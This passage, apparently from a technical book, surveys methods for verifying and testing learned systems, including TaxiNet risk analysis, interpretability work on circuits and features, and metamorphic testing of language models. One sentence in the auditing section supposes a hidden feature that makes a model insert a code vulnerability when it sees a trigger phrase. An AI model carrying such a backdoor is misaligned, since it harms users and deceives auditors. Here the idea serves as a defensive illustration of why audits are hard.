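The method breaks down at step 3 when the part is learned. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a formal check of such a part infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. They propose using the assumption to monitor the network's estimates while the system runs. The monitor has no access to the vehicle's true position, so it can check only whether the sequence of estimates could lead to unsafe behaviour. It is therefore stricter than the original assumption and may reject some safe sequences.

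Without a formal check, the network's guarantee is only statistical. Suppose its estimate is within 1 metre for 99.9% of pictures. At ten pictures a second, the vehicle takes 1,000 pictures in less than two minutes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 estimates meet the assumption is again 0.37. One bad estimate won't necessarily push the vehicle out of its lane, but the proof no longer rules that out. Real errors tend to come in runs, though, because a shadow that causes an error in one picture will usually still be there in the next.

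### A closed-loop analysis of TaxiNet

Engineers can extend a statistical guarantee to the whole system by calculating with probabilities instead of proving that errors never happen. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers planes along taxiways. The system's network, TaxiNet, uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. The plane is safe if it stays within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

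The researchers ran the network on 11,108 pictures with known answers. They sorted the positions into five groups and the headings into three, and counted how often the network mistook one group for another. These are the results for heading.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
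| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They replaced the camera and network with these probabilities, added simple models of the controller and the plane, and used a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate the chance of reaching a forbidden state. The size of the network does not affect this calculation.

Two steps can be worked out by hand from the published probabilities. A plane starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. In 27% of cases the controller turns it right unnecessarily, mostly because the network has misclassified "straight" as "left". The plane is now to the right of the line and pointing right. From there, the controller turns it right again in 3.7% of cases, which takes it past the limit. The chance of failing this way within two steps is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%.

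Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which checks the values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed, and on those the network's accuracy for heading was 76%, up from 70%. The guard reduced the calculated risk of failure, but the model used to calculate that risk gives every new picture the same chance of passing, whereas in fog, for example, several in a row might fail.

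The whole analysis depends on the assumption that the test pictures represent the conditions in which the plane will operate. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones and found that the network's accuracy for heading was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then calculated the worst-case probability that a plane would stray too far from the centre line over two stretches of 20 steps, given that it was at least 90% likely to start on the line and pointing straight.

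| Light in the two stretches | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| All pictures pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Someone also had to suspect that light mattered before separating the pictures by brightness, and a wet taxiway might need a separate table.

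Watson and colleagues give a rule for limiting the risk of failure over a journey of several stretches. If a plane that meets a certain condition at the start of a stretch has at most an ε risk of failing during it, and still meets the condition at the end if it hasn't failed, then the risk over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.01 and 20 stretches, that is about 18%. The rule resembles Dijkstra's formula but doesn't require the stretches to be independent, because ε limits the risk from every start that meets the condition.

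### Testing parts, connections and updates

In everyday work, engineers do much of this checking with tests. A unit test checks one part alone, and an integration test checks whether parts work together. For example, if an estimator returns angles in degrees and the controller reads them as radians, both could pass their unit tests, but an integration test would expose the mistake.

A unit test of conventional code can usually check for an exact answer, but a test of a learned component typically checks for a minimum score on a set of examples, and the right minimum depends on the rest of the system. Of their 80 groups of quality attributes, Lewis and colleagues judged that 44 could be tested on the learned component alone, but 40 of those 44 also involved requirements from the larger system. Speed is one example, because an accurate estimate is useless if it arrives too late for the controller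 to use. In their survey of 22 practitioners, about 19% of the answers on what to test concerned accuracy and similar measures, and only about 6% concerned delay.

When someone edits conventional code, tools can trace which parts depend on the edited line and select the regression tests to rerun. They can't do this when the change is a new set of weights. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem on simulated robots whose tasks have four phases: reach, grasp, lift and place. A separate network controls each phase, and the researchers swapped in retrained versions one at a time.

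In a task where two arms fit a peg into a hole, one version of a network succeeded in 88% of trials when tested on its own, while the alternatives succeeded in at most 32%. Including the good version changed the success rate of the whole task by up to 52 percentage points. But a good part does not always help the whole system. In a door-opening task, a better grasping network raised the success rate of a failing chain of networks by 83 points, while a better network for the final phase produced no similar gain.

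The researchers then compared ways of deciding whether to accept an update, using 48 updates to the peg task. Testing only the new part and retesting the whole chain each gave the right decision for 36. A hybrid method, which retested the chain only when the old and new parts had similar scores, was right for 39 and needed half as much testing as a full retest every time. The full retest did no better partly because it allowed small losses that the reference answers counted as failures. A difference of three decisions on one simulated task is a weak basis for a general rule, but the results suggest that unit tests of learned parts can be informative when one part clearly limits the whole.

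### Finding the part that failed

When a running pipeline fails, engineers need to know which part to repair. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) compare two runs of the same pipeline. The first run processes an ordinary picture, and their tool records the output of every part. The second processes the same picture with added fog, snow or noise. Each part has a rule about what should stay the same, such as the label on a speed sign, and the run counts as a failure if any part breaks its rule.

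The tool scores each part by the fraction of failed runs in which it broke its rule, then divides each score by the sum of all the scores to get that part's share of the blame. If an object detector broke its rule in 60 of 100 failed runs and a sign reader in 20, their scores would be 0.6 and 0.2, and their shares 75% and 25%. The tool also counts it against a part if that part executes in only one of the two runs.

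Chowdhury and D'Souza tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, which has one network that detects objects and five that classify some of them. Only two of the classifiers ran during the experiment. The researchers present each network's score as its share of blame. In fog, the published scores were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign reader and 0.10 for the main-signal reader. In snow, they were 0.22, 0.13 and 0.03. Shares should add up to 1, but these add up to 0.85 in fog and 0.38 in snow, so the exact figures are hard to interpret. The detector had the highest score under every kind of disturbance listed.

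In a test on three classifiers working side by side on small images, the tool estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points of the true value. But it picked the wrong classifier as the least accurate, because the two weakest differed by only 0.16 points.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. If the detector cuts a sign in half and the reader then misreads it, the method attributes the error to both parts. An engineer could settle this by giving the reader the detector's original output and checking whether it still misreads the sign. The method also misses stable errors because it compares each part with its own earlier output, so a sign reader that always mistakes 80 for 60 would get a perfect score.

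### Modular and end-to-end driving

To test parts separately, a tester must be able to check what one part passes to the next. In a modular self-driving system, a perception part lists nearby objects, a prediction part estimates where they will go, and a planning part chooses a path. Engineers can compare the list of objects with what was on the road. They can also give the planner an invented list that includes a child running into the street. An end-to-end system replaces these parts with one network that turns camera pictures into driving commands.

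Joint training can improve performance because a list of objects leaves things out. An entry with a pedestrian's position and speed doesn't record that she is looking at her phone. Separate training may also penalize missing a parked car behind a fence as heavily as missing one in the vehicle's path, while joint training adjusts the whole network to improve the driving. But the numbers passed between the layers of a jointly trained network have no agreed meaning, so a tester can't state what they should be and can no longer unit-test the perception part.

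The leading developers have made different choices. In early 2024, Tesla announced in the release notes for version 12 of its driving software that a single end-to-end network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ for city streets. An auditor reading 200 lines an hour could have read that code in about ten months. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, the head of Tesla's AI software, defended the end-to-end approach, arguing in part that the boundary between perception and planning is hard to define.

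Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, argued in 2024 for a "compound" system made of several parts, partly for redundancy. It wants one subsystem to perceive the road with cameras and another to do so separately with radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). Heavy rain could still affect both at once, so engineers have to measure how often they fail together.

Waymo described a hybrid design in December 2025. Its networks exchange learned numbers, so engineers can train them jointly, but they also produce explicit descriptions of objects and road layout. A separate layer checks the proposed path before the vehicle follows it. Tesla has also said its network can produce readable intermediate outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space. These are the companies' own accounts, and showing which design is safer would take a very large number of miles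 on the road.

If a jointly trained system keeps readable outputs, testers can still compare its list of objects with the road and find out which kinds of object it misses. But if the planner also receives learned numbers, the list may not determine the driving. The network could list a cyclist correctly and still plan a path that does not account for her. Engineers can test for this by deleting the cyclist from the list and seeing whether the path changes. If they make the list the planner's only input, it does determine the driving, but the planner again loses all the information that the list leaves out.

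A separate checking layer is easier to audit because it can have a precise contract, which is to reject any path that comes too close to a listed object. Engineers could prove that a short conventional program meets this contract. The proof would assume that the list is complete, which depends on a learned part. If that part leaves a pedestrian off the list, the checker could approve a path that would hit her.

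## Taking a trained network apart

Engineers choose the parts of a modular driving system, but anyone who wants to examine the parts of a trained network must first find them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, look for parts that each do one recognisable job. To test a proposed part, they remove or alter it and measure how the output changes.

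### One neuron, several concepts

A single node, or neuron, is the obvious candidate for a part, and some neurons have one clear function, such as the car detector in InceptionV1. But many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely reason, called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

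For example, a larger spam filter might use two neurons to record which of three topics a message is about.

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raffle | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Hotel booking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes for all three topics, so it has no sensible label. A later layer can still recover each topic. To check for a raffle, it multiplies the two values by the numbers in the raffle row, adds the results and applies a ReLU. A raffle message gives 1, while a message about either of the other topics gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0. A message about both a raffle and an invoice gives 0.5 for each of those topics and 0 for hotels. If a message covers all three, the values cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme works as long as few topics occur together.

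An auditor who switched off neuron 1 would erase the raffle signal and weaken the other two. The useful parts of this network are the three patterns across neurons shown in the rows of the table.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network used to search for such patterns. Its input is the list of neuron values at one point in a model, collected while the model processes a large amount of text. It converts this list into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any particular piece of text. It then rebuilds the original neuron values from the features. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt values and the use of many features at once.

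In the example, the ideal features are the three topic readings. The second step multiplies each row of the table by its reading and adds the results. This returns exactly 1 and 0 for a raffle message, but for a message about a raffle and an invoice it returns values half as large as the originals, so even the ideal features can leave an error.

Researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active. To test the label, they can suppress or strengthen the feature, pass the altered values back to the model, and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. They can also run the model on values rebuilt from the features to measure how much the features miss. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a test that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text only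 about as well as GPT-4 would have after 10% of its training.

Another problem is feature splitting. A larger autoencoder tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, and an extremely large one could assign a separate feature to every passage in its training data. The number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder size the researchers chose.

### Tracing one answer

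Features become more informative once researchers know how they affect each other. Transcoders are similar to autoencoders, but their features calculate what a block of neurons would have produced. Ameisen and colleagues substitute these features for the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. On an 18-layer model, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.

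They then construct an attribution graph for a single prompt, using the prompt, the token the model produced and the replacement model. The graph shows the active features, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the answer. The number on each arrow is the source feature's value multiplied by the weight connecting it to the target.

We can do the same for h1 in the toy spam filter, using the friend's raffle message, which has four links. The arrow from the links contributes 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, the one from the word "prize" contributes 1.9, and the one from the address book contributes −2.4. Adding the constant −0.5 gives h1 a value of 2.2.

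In a real model the features don't reproduce everything, so Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" for whatever is missing. They also copy the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others, from the original model's run. A complete graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain.

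In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one.

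The researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". They had labelled the groups of features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

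The researchers also prompted the model for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. Altering these features at the line break affected the last word of the second line, but altering them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

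Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they stress that even these successful cases cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs also did not show why attention moved information from one token to another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) began to address this. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features.

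### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to take apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small models of Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

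The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of nodes and the connections between them, that could still do the task well. It held every node outside the circuit at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit from the network, performance on the task fell sharply.

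One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron detected the opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer used the first signal to locate the opening mark and copied the second to where the closing mark belonged.

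Another circuit closes nested lists, in which one pair of square brackets contains others. It estimates the depth of nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Two such brackets in 10 tokens would average 0.2 and one would average 0.1, but two in 100 tokens would average 0.02. If this explanation is right, the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this and found that it did. They could also make it treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

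Lengthening the list also fooled dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a successful removal test, because the explanation predicted failures on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of the same ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They analysed three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple, and each circuit took a researcher about a day.

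They don't expect to build leading models this way, so they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between them. When they changed a sparse model's signal for whether a quotation mark was single or double and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually. This is not true of dense models.

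### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders describe the values that pass through a network. Parameter decomposition divides the weights that calculate those values, and it works on ordinary dense networks. The input is a trained network and a collection of text, and the output is a list of simple matrices that together approximate each original weight matrix W:

```
W ≈ U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + U3·V3ᵀ + ...
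```

Each term measures how strongly the incoming numbers match one pattern, V, then multiplies a second pattern, U, by that strength and adds the result to the output. For example, if V1 is (1, 1) and U1 is (2, 0), the input (3, 4) matches V1 with a strength of 3 × 1 + 4 × 1 = 7, so the first term adds 7 × (2, 0) = (14, 0) to the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also train a second network to estimate which parts the model needs at each token. They try to keep the number of needed parts small, while requiring the model's output to stay almost the same when they partly or wholly remove any of the others.

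Removing all the seemingly unneeded parts together would be too weak a test. Suppose one part raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both look unnecessary, but removing either one alone would change it a lot. The researchers therefore use an adversarial test, in which an optimiser searches for the most damaging combination of removals.

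They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. When the researchers varied the number of parts allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all the features available to them, however many there were. This suggests that the parts reflect the network rather than just the chosen settings.

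The model assigns a probability of 58.6% to "her" after "The princess lost". The researchers searched for the parts responsible twice, with and without the adversarial test, and then measured the probability of "her" under three conditions.

| Parts selected | All other parts off | Other parts at random strengths | Other parts at damaging strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, found without the adversarial test | 89.5% | 96.9% | Below 0.05% |
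| 150, found with it | 100.0% | 99.9% | 44.3% |

Four of the six parts carry to the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. Together, the six also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the whole model does, because they leave out the parts that support other words. The last column shows that many of the supposedly irrelevant parts matter. Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the earlier research on circuits.

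Even the larger account is incomplete. When the researchers ran the whole model on only the parts it was supposed to need, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. It withstood a short adversarial search reasonably well, but a search eight times as long destroyed its predictions. The researchers say complete resistance might not be desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right level of resistance.

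Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, have since demonstrated a related method on Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. They tie each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which rules out many other ways of dividing the same matrix.

### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Removal tests cover only the prompts and changes someone tries. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of a network into proofs about its accuracy across all inputs.

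The networks in this study were 151 tiny transformers. Each reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

This happens because the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy whichever number receives the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 30 and 31, for example, 31 receives about 77% of the attention and 30 receives most of the rest.

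The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. Four of them show the pattern.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into its paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

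The second proof needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. If no single wrong number can make the network answer wrongly, no mixture of them can either, because attention produces a weighted average. The third proof saves more work by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for them.

The refinement tightens bounds that treat related terms as independent, as with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). The explanation shows that some terms in the transformer hardly change when one of the input numbers changes, so the proof can handle the average of such a term exactly and use a worst-case bound only for the small remainder. This doubles the proved accuracy for about the same amount of work.

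This gives a way to measure understanding, because a good explanation makes the proof shorter, or makes the bound tighter for the same length. Gross and colleagues also estimated how many numbers a person would still have to measure to describe the network fully, if the explanation's assumptions were right. They estimated about a billion for the first proof, 16,000 for the second and 8,000 for the third. Among proofs of a given length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, though with a lot of scatter.

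*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, whatever method produced it. A program takes the weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. Such a score would be more objective than asking researchers whether they found a graph satisfying. The paper cites later work using this approach by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

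So far, though, the method has a serious weakness, which is that a proof must assume small errors add up unless it explains why they cancel. If a calculation contains 100 random errors, each of up to 0.01 in either direction, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 0.1 or less. A proof that doesn't explain the cancellation has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that control attention and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

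### Is there a short explanation to find?

Researchers disagree about whether a readable account of a large network exists. Optimists think that networks contain a lot of simple structure and that the main obstacle is finding the right parts. People could not do all of this work by hand, since one pronoun in a very small model involved 150 parts. In automated interpretability, AI systems label the parts and trace the circuits. Gao and colleagues suspect that a shortage of good parts also holds back this approach. If so, better parts would let AI systems do far more of the work than people could.

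AI systems already write many of the labels, with mixed results. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the automatic labels for two parts missed the main pattern, which was that both parts responded near the beginning of a text.

Other recent evidence favours the optimists. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, found that a small part of a model's computation can reproduce the most probable tokens in its output. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) examined a standard task in which a model has to work out who receives something, such as completing "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". No single circuit accounted for the task in any of three models, but the circuits for different prompts fell into clusters. Explaining the task might therefore require several circuits, but not a new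 one for every prompt.

Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* makes the pessimistic case that some behaviour can't be compressed into anything much shorter than the computation itself. It uses Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which applies to a process if nobody can predict its result without doing about as much work as the process does. Wolfram argues that training finds whatever solutions work, whether or not people can understand them, and that requiring understandable ones would probably give up much of what makes networks successful. The essay also quotes Chris Olah's suggestion that most features may be too rare for researchers to detect, like dark matter in astronomy.

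Weight-sparse models need a lot of compute, which fits Wolfram's argument, but part of that need comes from training methods and chips designed for dense networks. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

Neither side has shown that it is right. Nobody has proved that a trained language model is irreducible, and failing to find a short explanation does not prove that none exists. The clearest successes in finding short explanations come from tasks that researchers chose because they looked simple.

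Some of the disagreement is about what an explanation has to include. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much, because the numbers follow no rule, but one sentence can explain how to use it. A language model's knowledge of state capitals may be similar, and an auditor could understand how the model looks them up without listing them all. This distinction doesn't help with a skill like playing Go, which seems to consist of many exceptions that affect one another.

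Rare behaviour is a particular problem for auditors. An account of a model could reproduce 99.9% of its ordinary output and still leave out a feature that responds to one phrase by making the model insert a vulnerability into code. The omission would hardly affect the average score, but finding that feature might be the whole purpose of the audit.

### What an auditor can conclude from part of an explanation

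A partial explanation can establish that a mechanism exists and affects the output. After the experiment with California, an auditor could reasonably conclude that the Texas features help to produce "Austin", but not that they are the only route, and the graph did contain another.

It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a large spam filter treats messages differently because of the sender's nationality. Finding no feature for nationality would be weak evidence that it doesn't, because the relevant computation could be in the error nodes, in the attention patterns or in parts that pruning removed. The six-part account of "her" shows how an incomplete account can mislead, since it passed two of the three tests despite leaving out many parts that mattered.

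Weight-sparse networks make such claims easier to check because they have fewer connections. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. An auditor could examine the other 32 one by one. The main components of the nested-list circuit have 283 connections, and the components that the simplified account leaves out add another 1,217.

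Even an incomplete explanation can show an auditor where to look for failures. Someone who knew that a model averages its bracket signal would test very long lists, which a test set of ordinary programs might not contain. Any failure this revealed would be real even if the explanation turned out to be partly wrong.

A compact proof supports a stronger conclusion because it covers every input and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The 95.3% proof would show an auditor that the network is right on at least 16 million of its 16.8 million inputs. It would leave about 790,000 in doubt, although a typical network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The 70.2% proof would leave about 5 million in doubt for the same network.

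## Checking behaviour when the right answer is unknown

An auditor who can't explain a network can still run it and judge its outputs. Running it is easy, but judging the outputs requires a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. For most inputs to a learned system, nobody has written down the correct output. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. People can supply the answers by hand, but at five seconds per message, one person would need about 35 working weeks to label a million emails as spam or not spam.

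Language models make the problem worse, for reasons that Terragni (2026) lists in *From Untestable to Testable*. Their answers are open-ended, a question may have several good answers, a small change of wording can change the output, and the same request may produce different text each time. A company that builds on a ready-made model often has no labelled examples, because it never had to collect any for training.

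### Relations between outputs

Metamorphic testing compares outputs with each other, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998 for conventional software. Terragni illustrates it with a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 4,817 can run the program on 4,817 and −4,817. If the results differ, the program has a bug.

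In general, a metamorphic relation has this form:

```
if Ri(x1, x2) then Ro(f(x1), f(x2))
```

Here f is the system, Ri is the relation between the two inputs (one is the negative of the other), and Ro is the relation the outputs must then satisfy (they are equal).

One sensible relation for the toy spam filter is that adding a link should never make a message look less like spam. A friend's message with no "prize" scores −1.81 with one link and −2.35 with two, so the network breaks the relation. A tester who looked only at the verdicts would miss this, because the filter delivers both messages.

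Another relation is that adding a sender to the address book should never turn a delivered message into spam. The raffle message scores 4.25 from a stranger and 0.2 from a friend. The score changes in the right direction, so the test passes, but the friend's message still goes to spam. Similarly, a squaring program that always returned zero would pass Terragni's test.

A tester has to write a metamorphic relation only once. A program can then apply it to as many unlabelled messages as the tester can collect. Terragni suggests that engineers start with five to ten relations specific to their system and watch whether the violation rate rises when the model or its instructions change.

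### Random inputs and second systems

In property-based testing, the tester states something that must be true of every output, and a tool generates random inputs to look for an exception. For example, decoding the tokens from nanochat's tokenizer should always return the original text, so the tool would test this on thousands of random strings in different alphabets.

Suppose the property for the spam filter is that every message from a sender in the address book arrives. The tool might generate a friend's message with the word "prize" and 37 links, which the network sends to spam. Such tools usually simplify a failing input before reporting it, so that an engineer can learn more from it. If this one keeps removing links while the message still fails, it stops at four links and reports the raffle message.

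The result depends on how the tool generates its inputs. If the tool never produced a message with more than three links, the network would pass every time. The property also covers only part of what people want from the filter, since a filter that delivered every message would satisfy it.

Differential testing means running two systems on the same input and investigating any disagreement. The four-rule filter and the toy network disagree on 188 of the 404 possible inputs. In 186 of these cases the network sends a friend's message to spam, and in the other two it rejects a stranger's message that has two or three links and no "prize". A person still has to decide which filter is right each time, but for fewer than half of the inputs.

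A differential test misses mistakes that both systems make. For example, it wouldn't report the hotel's booking confirmation with five links, because both filters send it to spam. Networks trained on similar data are especially likely to make the same mistakes, so the two pedestrian detectors might share some.

### CheckList

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combines several of these ideas in CheckList, a method for testing models that process language. Testers list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and try three types of test on each. The researchers applied CheckList to commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The results below are for Google's service in November 2019.

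| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't matter | Replace one place name with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change whose effect has a known direction | Adding "You are lame." must not make the text more positive | 34.6% |

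Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests. Minimum functionality tests do need correct answers, but a template can supply them for many sentences at once. The tester fills the blanks in "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" from lists, and every resulting sentence is negative. Ten negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 2,000 labelled sentences.

These tests revealed faults that ordinary accuracy scores did not show. BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard test set, but it failed 84.8% of the tests with a negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." A version of BERT that answers questions about short texts was asked who was a doctor when the text stated that John was not and Mary was. It wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of such cases, but was wrong in only 3.2% when the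 man and the woman were swapped.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether the method helped testers. They divided 18 people into three equal groups and gave them two hours to find faults in a model that detects duplicate questions.

| Help given | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List of abilities and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

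The figures are averages per person, and a bug counts if the participant who found it rated it worth fixing. Most of the gain came from the list of abilities, since the templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person. The groups were small, with six people each, and participants rated their own findings, although another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial service tested it with CheckList and found many new bugs, even though they had already tested it extensively.

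### Half a million tests on language models

The models in those experiments are now old, but testers have adapted the approach to language models, for instance in *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025). Cho, Ruberto and Terragni report the largest set of results in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. In one test, GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. It answered "neutral" at first, but when the input was paraphrased it answered that the sentence did follow.

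On average, the models broke the relation in 18% of tests. The rate ranged from almost zero to 80% depending on the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest overall rate of the three models, at 14%.

The test data came with correct answers to the original inputs, so the researchers could also check how many mistakes the method would have missed. They sorted the tests by whether the model's original answer was correct and whether the relation held.

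| Original answer | Relation held | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53% | 11% |
| Wrong | 27% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests, but only 10% of all tests had both a wrong original answer and a broken relation. The metamorphic tests therefore missed almost three-quarters of the wrong answers, usually because the model gave a similar wrong answer to the changed input. In another 11% of tests, the relation was broken although the original answer was correct, so checking that answer alone would have found nothing.

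Some of those alarms were false. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes their tool, reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Many came from changes that altered more than they should have. One test misspelled "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile and still required the same answer. Others came from comparing the outputs. For example, the program treated "son" and "successor" as different answers, although both describe how Charles II was related to Charles I. Squaring a number avoids both problems because the change and the comparison are exact.

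Cho and colleagues also repeated every failed test until it had run ten times. Of these tests, 28% failed all ten times and 62% failed at least six times. An engineer who sees one failure therefore can't be sure of seeing it again. As with the raffle message, the failure also doesn't identify a line of code to repair.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

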